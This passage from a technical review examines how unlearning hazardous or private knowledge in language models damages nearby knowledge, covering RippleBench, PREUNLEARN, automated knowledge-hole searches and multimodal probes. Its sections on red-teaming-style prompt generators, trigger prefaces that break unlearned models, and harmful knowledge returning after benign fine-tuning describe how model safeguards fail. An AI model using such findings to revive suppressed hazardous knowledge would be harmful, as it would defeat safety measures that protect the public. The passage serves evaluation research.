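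However, the correct choice is B or C in 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this cannot affect the knowledge-delta because both models are tested on the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. A damaged model that always answered C would score 44%, and one that always answered A would score 10%. Shuffling the answer choices would remove this problem.

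### Rank as a measure of distance

RippleBench defines the distance of an article as its position in the search results for the seed topic. Rinberg and colleagues describe what this looks like for influenza B virus:

| Rank | Relation to influenza B | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Nearly the same topic | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Close, possibly useful for harm | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
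| 50–100 | Related, less directly harmful | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Same branch of virology | Virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | General biomedicine | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Unrelated | Berkeley DB (database software), lists of films |

Articles at the same rank can differ widely in how similar they are to their targets. Wikipedia has many articles about influenza, so the 400th result may still be about a related virus, but it has few about the Hadza people of Tanzania, so the 50th result there may already be off topic. Ambiguous names can also put unrelated articles near the top. The closest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide that the US military used, is about a music album with the same title, and the blood orange comes sixth.

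The crowd workers also checked the ranking by choosing which of two articles from a base topic's list was more closely related to the topic. When one article came from the top ten and the other from far down the list, their choice matched the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, it matched about half the time, no better than chance. The ranking is therefore good enough for comparing broad bands of distance but not for comparing rank 300 with rank 700.

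Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how many other articles lie in between. Rinberg and colleagues plotted their main result both ways and found the same ranking of methods and the same recovery of accuracy with distance.

Topics that appear at several distances distort the far end of the curve, whichever scale one uses. Mumps virus is the sixth neighbor of virion host shutoff, a process by which some viruses disable a cell, and it may also be the 600th neighbor of some toxin. RippleBench would then count it at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. But a model that unlearns hazardous biology unlearns all the seed topics together, so any damage to mumps virus probably comes from its closeness to virology. Counting it again at rank 600 makes distant damage look larger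 than it is. Rinberg and colleagues considered keeping only the smallest distance for each topic, but chose the simpler method of counting them all. Keeping only the smallest seems better for measuring how far damage spreads.

### Eight methods on one model

The researchers did not unlearn anything themselves. They used models that another group had already produced from Llama3-8B-Instruct and published, with eight snapshots from the course of each method's training. Two of the eight methods are gradient difference and RMU. The others are:

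- RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial attacks on the model's activations during unlearning;
- RepNoise, which pushes the representations of harmful text toward random noise;
- ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the topic;
- RR, which moves the representations of unwanted text into an unrelated direction;
- TAR, which prepares the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge;
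- PB&J, which removes the activation directions that belong to the unwanted concept and keeps those that belong to retained ones.

The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. All eight unlearned models did markedly worse at distance 1, where gradient difference and TAR lost more than 25% relative to the original, and RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J lost less. Accuracy generally recovered as the topics became more distant, but some loss remained past rank 50. Gradient difference and TAR showed losses across the whole range. RR and PB&J came close to the original model's accuracy at the greatest distances, even in their last snapshots.

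The accuracy curves of different methods rise and dip at the same distances. Rinberg and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which happen to be harder at some distances. This is a good reason to compare each method's accuracy with the original model's instead of looking at raw accuracy.

In the snapshots, RMU's accuracy fell steadily over the eight stages. ELM's fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, and gradient difference also declined before partly recovering. At distances 1, 50 and 500, methods that forgot more near the target also tended to lose more far away, and no method avoided this trade-off. Rinberg and colleagues also found no method clearly better than the rest in an earlier version with 49,247 questions.

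The earlier version also reported sharp breaks in the loss rather than smooth gradients, and concluded that unlearning followed the label "is a WMDP topic" more closely than any continuous measure of distance. The later version reports gradual recovery. The two descriptions are compatible if accuracy jumps between the WMDP questions and everything else and then climbs slowly, which is roughly what the later curves show. But a smooth function of distance fits the damage poorly near the target, where the loss is largest.

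The team then repeated the evaluation on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. With ELM, the curves for all four models were nearly identical, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the curve's shape depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. The evidence for this is limited, because they tested only ELM on all four models, and tested RMU on just Llama3 and Zephyr. Two of the models are also closely related, since Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. All four are much smaller and less capable than current leading models.

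### The bomb next door

The largest jump in the curve is at its start, where the unlearned models did badly on the original WMDP questions but much better on questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. The earlier version found the gap even at distance 0, on new questions about the seed topics, so a model could fail a WMDP question about anthrax but answer other questions about the same bacterium.

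They offer two explanations. Current methods may suppress particular wordings without removing the underlying concept, or ambiguous words may create false neighbors, as when "mole" leads from a unit in chemistry to an animal. Ambiguity may contribute at distance 1 and beyond, but it can hardly explain a gap at distance 0, where no search for neighbors has taken place. The choice of scale explains some of the gap, since the gap is substantially smaller on the cosine scale than by rank.

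Part of the gap may instead reflect precise forgetting, because the new questions come from the main facts in a Wikipedia article, and many of those facts are harmless. WMDP includes questions on topics like the production of anthrax toxin, whereas a question drawn from the article on *Bacillus anthracis* may be about the shape of the bacterium. A model that forgets how the toxin is made but still knows that the bacterium is rod-shaped has done what a biosecurity team would want. The benchmark cannot separate this precision from under-forgetting. Rewording the original WMDP questions would be a cleaner test, because the knowledge tested would stay the same.

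A method can under-forget and over-forget at the same time. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy from 70% to 30% on the WMDP questions, to 52% on other hazardous facts about the same topics, and to 64% on questions about rhinoviruses and enteroviruses. The model has kept too much of what the developer wanted removed and has lost some of what it should have kept. Training longer would not help, because the methods that suppress more near the target also do more damage farther out. A developer who looked only at WMDP and a general exam would see a 40-point drop on WMDP and perhaps a one-point drop on the exam, and would notice neither problem.

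### Three layers of damage

RippleBench starts from one hazardous field, so its curve might be specific to that field. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) varies the target. It groups passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into ten subject clusters by embedding similarity, then draws ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, for a total of 100 unlearning targets. It measures damage to the forget set itself (intended damage), to other passages from the same cluster (same-domain damage) and to passages from the other nine clusters (distant-domain damage).

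Their measure is perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens. Su and colleagues divide the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that the typical probability of each token has halved.

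The team unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own predictions with the scores of the unwanted words lowered. They tested all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all six combinations, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower in the same domain and lowest in distant domains. With gradient ascent on Llama, the three ratios were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42. The damage extended beyond the cluster, making even text about unrelated subjects much less predictable to the model.

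Damage depended heavily on the method. Gradient ascent raised the forget-set ratio on Qwen to 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL stayed between 1.05 and 1.65 on both models, which suggests that they caused very little forgetting. Damage also varied by target. Under the same settings, removing some subjects caused wider damage than removing others, and some subjects were more easily damaged when a different one was the target. A curve averaged over many targets may therefore not describe any particular request well.

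Higher perplexity doesn't prove that a model has lost facts, because the model may only have become worse at predicting Wikipedia's phrasing. Su and colleagues therefore wrote multiple-choice questions from the same passages and used them to test the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 |
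| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 |
| Distant domains | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 |

By both perplexity and accuracy, damage is greatest on the forget set, smaller in the same domain, and smallest in distant domains, but the relative sizes differ. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in perplexity on distant text is 52% of the rise on the forget set, while the drop in accuracy is only 31% of the forget-set drop. The same-domain and distant-domain drops in accuracy are only 0.7 points apart, so in this experiment the evidence that related subjects lose more than unrelated ones comes mostly from perplexity. Accuracy on the forget set fell only to 52.1%, so even gradient ascent left most of the target's facts in place while slightly damaging everything else.

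### Predicting the damage in advance

Measuring a curve takes a full unlearning run for every candidate forget set. Su and colleagues asked whether someone could estimate the damage beforehand from the texts alone. They defined a quantity for each pair of a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e} = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

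A value near 0 means that the unlearning was selective, a value near 1 that it damaged both sets equally, and a value above 1 that it damaged the evaluation set more than the target. Because $\rho$ is a quotient, it doesn't measure how much the model forgot. If the forget-set ratio is 1.05 and the evaluation ratio is 1.03, $\rho$ is about 0.6, which suggests heavy leakage even though hardly anything has changed. NPO and UNDIAL sometimes produced ratios in this range.

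They then trained three kinds of regression model to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the texts. Some features describe only the forget set, such as the length and similarity of its passages, and others describe only the evaluation set. The rest compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their centroids (the average of each set's embeddings). The regression models did not use an unlearned model's weights or gradients.

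For the main test, they trained on eight subject clusters and predicted a ninth, repeating this until they had held out each of the nine once. They kept a tenth cluster out of this rotation. The table below shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that a predictor explains, for whichever predictor did best in the rotation. The last column shows the same predictor's $R^2$ on the tenth cluster.

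| Model | Method | Best predictor in rotation | $R^2$ in rotation | $R^2$ on tenth cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | Random forest | 0.53 | 0.51 |
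| Qwen2.5-7B | UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The features clearly carry information about damage before it happens, but predictions for a new subject were much worse with gradient ascent and, on Llama, with NPO. In some of these cases a different predictor did better on the tenth cluster, with plain ridge regression reaching 0.75 for gradient ascent on Qwen, but this is little help to someone who has to choose a predictor before seeing the results.

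For practical use, Su and colleagues care more about ranking forget sets by risk than about predicting exact values, but their ranking results are hard to reconcile. They report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models. Yet the full set of features reaches only 0.54 and 0.59 in a separate comparison on Llama, which they describe as using the same procedure. The tool would be dependable for choosing between forget sets at 0.93, but only a rough guide at 0.54. Until someone resolves the difference, it seems safer to assume the lower figures.

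The most useful single feature was the distance between the centroids of the forget set and the evaluation set. The farther apart they were, the less damage the evaluation set took. Centroid features alone gave rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, where they did as well as the full set of 80 features. Features of the evaluation set alone contributed little. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026), which looked at individual facts, similarly report larger losses on retained material whose representations are closer to the forget set.

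The predictor estimates damage before a new unlearning run, but it learned to do so from the results of 90 completed runs with the same model and method. A company that unlearns often could collect these results as it goes and use them to screen new requests. If a company only had to forget Rowling, it would be less work to unlearn her and measure the damage than to do all those runs first. The study also has no results for methods such as RMU that work on a model's representations, and Su and colleagues expect that the pattern may differ for them.

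### Where over-forgetting begins

A curve shows how much a model lost at each distance from the target, but the developer may have wanted part of that loss. Avian influenza is in the band that Rinberg and colleagues label "near or dual-use", meaning that the knowledge has both harmless and harmful applications. A biosecurity team might count a large drop there as a success, while a hospital would count it as damage. The curve doesn't show where intended removal ends and over-forgetting begins, so one can object that it doesn't measure over-forgetting at all.

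Rinberg and colleagues reply that RippleBench does not prescribe an ideal curve, because different applications need different trade-offs and the tool is meant to make the choice explicit. They take a position only on extreme cases, such as a perfectly flat curve, which they think would probably be bad because it would combine too much damage to distant topics with too little suppression of the target.

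This reply is fair for the middle of the curve, but the benchmark can support firmer judgments than the RippleBench paper claims. At ranks above 500 the topics include Berkeley DB and lists of films, and nobody who asks for the removal of hazardous biology wants the model to lose knowledge of those. Losses there are over-forgetting under any standard, apart from the repeated topics discussed above. A one-point drop across all 352,961 questions would be about 3,500 lost correct answers, which is more than the 2,466 questions RippleBench has on the seed topics. Readers can also use the curve to rank two methods without deciding on its ideal shape. If one method removes at least as much near the target and loses less among unrelated topics, it is better for both the hospital and the biosecurity team, provided they agree about the topics in between.

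Measuring each loss against a retrained model would give a more principled dividing line. Dolgova and Stich did this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They deleted all the nines and compared unlearned networks with one retrained on the other digits. Digits whose representations were closer to the nines lost more accuracy relative to the retrained network, both with gradient ascent and with a method that assigns random labels to the deleted images. This extra loss is therefore over-forgetting, and it is concentrated near the target.

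Nobody is likely to retrain a large language model without hazardous biology just to get a baseline, and that baseline might not suit the request anyway. A retrained model could still piece together some of the hazardous knowledge from ordinary textbooks, so a biosecurity team may want to remove more than retraining would. In that case, some loss beyond the retrained model's curve is deliberate.

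So the requester has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable damage. One option is to list in advance the topics where damage is acceptable. This is easier when topics fall into tiers, as they do in Peleg and colleagues' scheme, which runs from other facts about the Challenger shuttle to unrelated accidents. With 70,706 topics, a developer would need a model to sort them, and its mistakes would matter most between rank 10 and rank 100, where the decision is hardest. For influenza B, this band includes viral pneumonia and the rhinovirus, which causes many common colds.

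## Automated searches for lost knowledge that fixed tests miss

Rinberg and colleagues chose all of RippleBench's topics before testing any unlearned model. A fixed test like this can show that removing knowledge about weapons damaged a model's answers about mushrooms only if it includes questions about mushrooms. An automated search instead tries questions on the unlearned model and uses the ones the model gets wrong to decide what to try next.

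Automated searches for lost knowledge come from red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test questions for another, and a classifier flagged offensive or harmful answers. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, look for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and answers badly afterward.

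### Four conditions for a knowledge hole

Ko and colleagues call a prompt a **knowledge hole** if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model gives a high-quality answer.
3. The unlearned model gives a low-quality answer.
4. Nothing in the forget set would help to answer it.

The first condition excludes strings of random words, which would confuse any model. The fourth excludes what the developer meant to remove, but also some harmless facts. If a forget document defines COVID-19, a question asking for that definition can't count as a hole. Peleg and colleagues would probably list such a fact as one to keep, so by their standard this definition of a hole misses some over-forgetting.

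### How the search works

The search starts with a language model that reads each forget sample, picks out a few terms and writes a harmless question about each. For example, a passage on building a pipe bomb leads to a question about the uses of potassium nitrate in agriculture. Ko and colleagues did this for 50 harmful samples on topics such as weapons and drug abuse, and for 200 samples from the biology texts that accompany WMDP. They call the resulting questions "adjacent" and choose them without using the unlearned model.

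To find failures farther away, they trained a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. This generator receives a seed question and writes a new one, which the unlearned model answers. GPT-4o mini then gives the pair a score $J(q,r)$, where $q$ is the question and $r$ the answer. The score is 0 if the question is invalid, 10 if the answer is gibberish, and otherwise somewhere in between, with worse answers scoring higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator $\pi$ to increase

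$$J(q,r) + \lambda_1 N_{\text{words}}(q) + \lambda_2 N_{\text{meaning}}(q) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_3 H(\pi)$$

The two $N$ terms reward questions that differ from the others in wording or meaning. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalizes the generator for drifting from a reference model, and the entropy term $H$ rewards it for staying unpredictable. Without such terms, the generator could find one question that breaks the model and keep repeating it. The method also depends on its seeds, which mix adjacent questions that give the generator early successes to learn from with questions based on the retain set that push it toward other subjects.

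Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 during training. GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any that a forget sample would help to answer, and a similarity filter removed near-duplicates. They call the questions that remained latent. For the model unlearned with RMU, these two steps cut 1,627 questions to 359 and then to 75. For the other three models, between 300 and 350 questions remained.

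The filter enforces the first and fourth conditions, and keeping only the worst answers enforces the third, but nothing enforces the second. The original model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the latent questions for three of the four methods, compared with 7.3 on the adjacent questions. It may therefore never have answered some of the latent questions especially well.

### Failure rates and standard benchmarks

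For RMU, Ko and colleagues used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They ran the other three methods themselves on Mistral-7B-Instruct, stopping when GPT-4o found no more harmful content in answers to the forget prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retain data. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary retain training. LLMU combines gradient ascent, retain training and a term that teaches the model to give irrelevant replies to forget prompts.

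GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 10, the same scale MT-Bench uses for open-ended answers. In the table, a failure is an answer that scored 1, which usually means it was incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent score | Adjacent failures | Latent score | Latent failures | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 5.9 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
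| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 6.1 → 1.1 | 89.4% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 6.2 → 1.2 | 82.3% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 98.7% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

MMLU scores barely changed for any method. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose for the three Mistral models, probably because they were trained on it as their retain set. Yet when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model output the word "here" repeatedly. The NPOGD model produced a string of ones when asked how to catch a butterfly. The LLMU model answered a question about healthy teeth with a remark about eating raw fish, and the RMU model produced a jumble of words when asked how virology relates to medicine.

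MT-Bench did detect some of the damage, with a relative drop of 24% for LLMU. A model can still choose the right letter on MMLU after losing the ability to write a paragraph, so the test format explains part of the gap. Better evidence that standard tests miss damage comes from a follow-up in which Ko and colleagues ran LLMU on all the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. The average MT-Bench score was 6.6, almost the original 6.7, yet the model failed about 60% of latent questions and 24% of adjacent ones.

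The failures also differed in subject. For the three Mistral models, the latent questions covered cooking, mythology and entertainment. For RMU, they were limited to viruses, vaccines and related research, although the generator had also started from questions based on general Wikipedia text. The RMU pattern fits the RippleBench result that damage shrinks with distance from the target.

### Worst cases and average damage

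The 98.7% in the table is 74 out of 75 questions that Ko and colleagues selected because the model had failed on them, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. It shows that the failures persist when the questions are asked again, but it doesn't estimate how often a user would encounter one. The adjacent rates are closer to such an estimate because nobody chose those questions by looking at the model's answers, though they cover only questions built from the vocabulary of the forget set.

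If $P(q)$ is the probability that a user asks question $q$, and $O(q)$ is the over-forgetting on it, then

$$\text{average damage} = \sum_q P(q)\, O(q), \qquad \text{worst-case damage} = \max_q O(q)$$

An automated search can show that severe failures exist but can't rule them out, because the generator may have missed them.

The search's average latent score can fail to reflect how damaged a model is, as LLMU's training checkpoints show. After 600 steps, GPT-4o flagged 4% of answers to the forget prompts as harmful, the model failed 0.6% of adjacent questions, and its MT-Bench score was 6.3. After 740 steps, GPT-4o flagged no answers as harmful, but the model failed 38.5% of adjacent questions and its MT-Bench score had dropped to 5.1. The second checkpoint was much more damaged, but the average latent scores were 1.27 for the first and 1.13 for the second, a difference that would be almost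 no help in choosing between them.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make the general point that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how frequent the failure is. They estimate how often a model produces some rare output for one fixed prompt, using importance sampling: sample from a distribution in which the event is common, then weight each sample by how much less likely it was under the real one. Applied to questions, the same identity would be

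$$\Pr_{q \sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi}\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } q]\,\frac{P(q)}{\pi(q)}\right]$$

so in principle the generator could yield a frequency as well as a list of failures. But this requires a usable model of what people ask, and the generator must give a reasonable probability to every kind of question that fails. One that has learned to write only about mushrooms and butterflies would miss the rest.

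A search can also start from ordinary prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, give two models the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how the answers differ. A second language model then uses the description to try to tell the two models apart on new prompts. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with a version that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from prompts about personality and values passed this test. About 10 of the 50 descriptions from prompts to complete text about people and other entities passed. On those prompts, the unlearned version more often left blanks or assigned people the wrong roles. The descriptions that passed separated the models only slightly better than chance, with an average score of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

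That sounds far milder than what Ko and colleagues found, though the models and targets differ too much for a direct comparison. Pope and colleagues sample typical answers and warn that they may miss rare or adversarial failures.

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, look for lost knowledge without choosing test questions. They run ordinary text through the original and unlearned models, break both sets of activations into a shared set of roughly 100,000 features, and have a language model label the features that unlearning changed. After RMU on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the labels identified the affected MMLU subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy, against 47% for random guessing. MMLU also determined which subjects counted as affected, so this result confirms only that the method finds damage that a fixed test can already detect.

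### Repairing what the search finds

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the adjacent and latent questions where they had found failures. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all the adjacent failures, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%, and a new search found latent questions on which 65.5% of answers failed. When they instead trained the model to match the original's predictions on the same questions, the new search found failures on only 15% of answers, but 90% of the answers to the forget prompts were harmful again. The repair questions were harmless, so most of the harmful knowledge must have survived unlearning, and LLMU had only suppressed it.

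They also added the failures to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. The latent failure rates in the new searches were 87%, 95% and 92%. The adjacent failure rate went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%. Finding several hundred failures evidently doesn't let the developer predict where the next ones will be.

### Broken answers and lost knowledge

GPT-4o mini helped to guide the search, filter the questions and grade the answers, so its judgment affects every step. Ko and colleagues regraded the answers from the full-weight experiment with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Across the three judges, the share of latent failures ranged from 58% to 61% and the share of adjacent failures from 21% to 24%. This agreement is reassuring for gibberish, which is easy to recognize, but it is weak evidence that the judges catch fluent answers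 with a wrong fact in them. The search would tend to miss those answers anyway because it keeps only answers with the highest badness score. If the model confidently named the wrong actor as Jack Torrance, the question might never enter the latent set.

A bad answer also doesn't necessarily mean missing knowledge, although the name "knowledge hole" implies it does. When asked how to wash one's hands, the GAKL model began with sensible advice about soap and sanitizer, then started repeating "here". It had apparently kept the facts but lost the ability to finish the answer. LLMU's latent answers did worse on relevance, scoring 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for fluency. The model had learned to give irrelevant replies to forget prompts, and this behavior seems to have spread to harmless prompts.

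In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked an RMU-unlearned model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added a preface containing terms such as "biosecurity", the model answered the same question with nonsense. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4% when each question followed an example from WMDP. The questions were the same, so missing facts can't explain the drop. A search that generates prompts full of virology terms could easily hit this trigger and record the failed answers as lost knowledge about vaccines.

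### Models that handle images and text

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, extend the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. They define a hole as lost ability on harmless inputs whose internal representations lie close to those of the forget set. In practice, they count a harmless image with a well-formed question as a hole if the forget set can't supply the answer, the original model answers correctly, and the unlearned model gives a degraded answer or refuses.

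Their probes keep the form of harmful answers but not the content. GPT-4o extracts coarse patterns, which are the structures of whole answers, such as an opening sentence followed by numbered steps, and fine patterns, which are harmless phrases such as "fill A with B". It then writes new prompts that use these patterns on topics such as cooking or gardening. In one probe, a person who has considered smashing the lid of a stubborn jar with a wooden spoon and prying the rim with a butter knife asks for other ways to open it. The researchers inspected all 800 probes by hand.

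This is a fixed list built from the forget set without feedback from the unlearned model, so it is more like the adjacent questions than the reinforcement-learning search. Its scores are averages over prompts that imitate the form of harmful answers, and such prompts may be uncommon in ordinary use.

You et al. removed unsafe answers in six categories from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. KL-Min in the table is a variant of GAKL. MM-Vet and VizWiz are standard tests of image understanding. GPT-4o graded the probe answers from 1 to 10.

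| Model | Method | Harmful requests answered | MM-Vet | VizWiz | Probes refused | Probe quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Original | 65.0% | 23.8 | 39.6 | 1.3% | 7.17 |
| LLaVA | KL-Min | 60.3% | 24.2 | 42.7 | 0.8% | 2.85 |
| LLaVA | Refusal training | 5.4% | 23.4 | 29.1 | 32.5% | 3.96 |
| LLaVA | RMU | 0.0% | 25.3 | 31.7 | 2.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen | Original | 17.0% | 47.3 | 43.9 | 3.5% | 7.19 |
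| Qwen | KL-Min | 24.8% | 53.1 | 42.5 | 3.7% | 7.13 |
| Qwen | Refusal training | 5.6% | 56.9 | 42.5 | 30.5% | 2.67 |
| Qwen | RMU | 0.0% | 44.3 | 42.9 | 6.9% | 1.19 |

RMU's results are the most striking, with near-normal MM-Vet scores but probe answers that score close to the minimum. You et al. say that all the standard methods systematically cause severe knowledge holes, which overstates their own data. KL-Min left Qwen's probe answers intact but didn't make the model safer. On LLaVA, it ruined the probe answers while removing almost none of the harmful behavior. NPO, which is not in the table, reduced both models to zero on every standard test, so those tests already showed its damage.

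Refusals explain part of the low scores after refusal training. LLaVA refused 32.5% of the probes. If each refusal scored 1 and every other answer kept the original average of 7.17, probe quality would be $0.325 \times 1 + 0.675 \times 7.17 \approx 5.2$. The actual score was 3.96, so refusals account for about 2.0 of the 3.2 points lost, and the remaining answers got worse too. On Qwen, the same calculation attributes 1.9 of 4.5 points to refusals. The true share may be higher, because the refusal detector looks for openings such as "I apologize" or "I can't" and could miss the "I don't know" replies that this training teaches. Refusals explain little of RMU's low scores, since both models refused fewer than 7% of the probes after RMU.

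You et al. also propose a repair, SPAR, which keeps the forget loss from acting on directions in the model's activations that seem to carry general sentence patterns. On LLaVA, it brought probe quality back to 7.07 with no harmful requests answered. On Qwen, it also restored probe quality, but the model then answered 80.3% of harmful requests, compared with 17.0% before any unlearning. They suspect that SPAR treated Qwen's refusal of harmful requests as a general pattern and shielded it too.

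## Experiments on which neighbors suffer and which to train on

An automated search can find hundreds of questions that an unlearned model fails, but it doesn't show what those questions have in common with the target. Chang and Lee ran a more controlled comparison. They chose three kinds of neighbor in advance, made a model forget the same ten people with four methods, and measured the damage to each kind. They then trained on each kind during unlearning to see which protected the model best. They conclude that the form of a question matters more than its subject. If they are right, developers would have an easier task, since copying the form of a question is much easier than listing everything related to a person.

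### Measuring the form of a question

The ten targets were famous people from several professions, including actors, singers and politicians. GPT-4o wrote questions from their Wikipedia pages, and Chang and Lee kept the ones that both GPT-4o and the model under test could answer without seeing the page. This left 150 forget questions. They produced 150 questions about same-domain neighbors and 182 about linked neighbors in the same way, and they found the linked neighbors through mutual Wikipedia links, as *Opt-Out* did.

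They built the 212 same-form questions from the forget questions themselves. GPT-4o replaced each name, date, organization, title and award with a placeholder, and the researchers then compared the masked questions by

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1', s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|, |s_2'|)}$$

where $s'$ is a masked question, $|s'|$ is its length in characters, and $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other.

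"When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" have 28 and 29 characters, and turning one into the other takes 13 edits, so their similarity is 1 − 13/29, or about 0.55. After masking the names, both read "When was {X} born?" and the similarity is 1. Chang and Lee count two questions as having the same form if their similarity is 0.75 or above, and different forms if it is 0.4 or below.

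The measure compares only spelling. "Where was {X} born?" is two edits away from "When was {X} born?" and scores 0.89, so it counts as the same form even though it asks for a different fact. "What is {X}'s date of birth?" asks for the same fact but can't score above 0.64, because it is ten characters longer.

The researchers grouped similar forget questions, kept groups of at least three, and had GPT-4o fill the masked templates with names that appeared in none of the other sets. They also required the linked and same-domain questions to differ in form from the forget questions, so those two sets test similarity of subject without similarity of form.

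### Losses at equal forgetting

To compare the four methods fairly, Chang and Lee adjusted the learning rate and the number of training passes until each method produced about the same amount of forgetting. Their score averages ROUGE-L recall, the probability of the right answer, the similarity in meaning between answers before and after unlearning, and a second model's check of whether the answer agrees with the reference. For the forget set, a higher score means more forgetting. The model scored 0.30 before unlearning, and they aimed for 0.65 to 0.75 afterward.

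The table shows the relative drop on each neighbor set for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no retain training. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer.

| Method | Forgetting score | Linked | Same-domain | Same-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.734 | 42.3% | 42.9% | 51.3% |
| NPO | 0.745 | 42.8% | 42.8% | 51.9% |
| Refusal training | 0.657 | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
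| DPO | 0.721 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% |

Same-form neighbors lost the most under every method, while linked and same-domain neighbors lost about as much as each other. This order held at both settings the researchers tried for each method. Same-form questions that were also linked or same-domain lost even more.

The choice of method mattered more than the kind of neighbor, though. Both methods that teach the model to refuse lowered scores on every set by at least 70%, and some of that drop is probably refusal rather than lost knowledge, as in the RWKU results. The gap between same-form and other neighbors was 4 to 12 points. Part of it comes from the starting scores, which were 0.77 for same-form questions and 0.71 to 0.73 for the others. But that can't explain the whole gap, because same-form questions scored lowest after gradient ascent.

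Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, but the scores in their appendix contradict this. There, same-domain neighbors lost more than same-form neighbors under gradient ascent (42% against 35%), refusal training (71% against 64%) and DPO (55% against 42%), and the two were level under NPO. Either the appendix or the claim must be wrong. Each TOFU neighbor set also has only 34 questions, so the evidence for the claim comes almost entirely from the ten real people.

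### Sentence form or the fact requested

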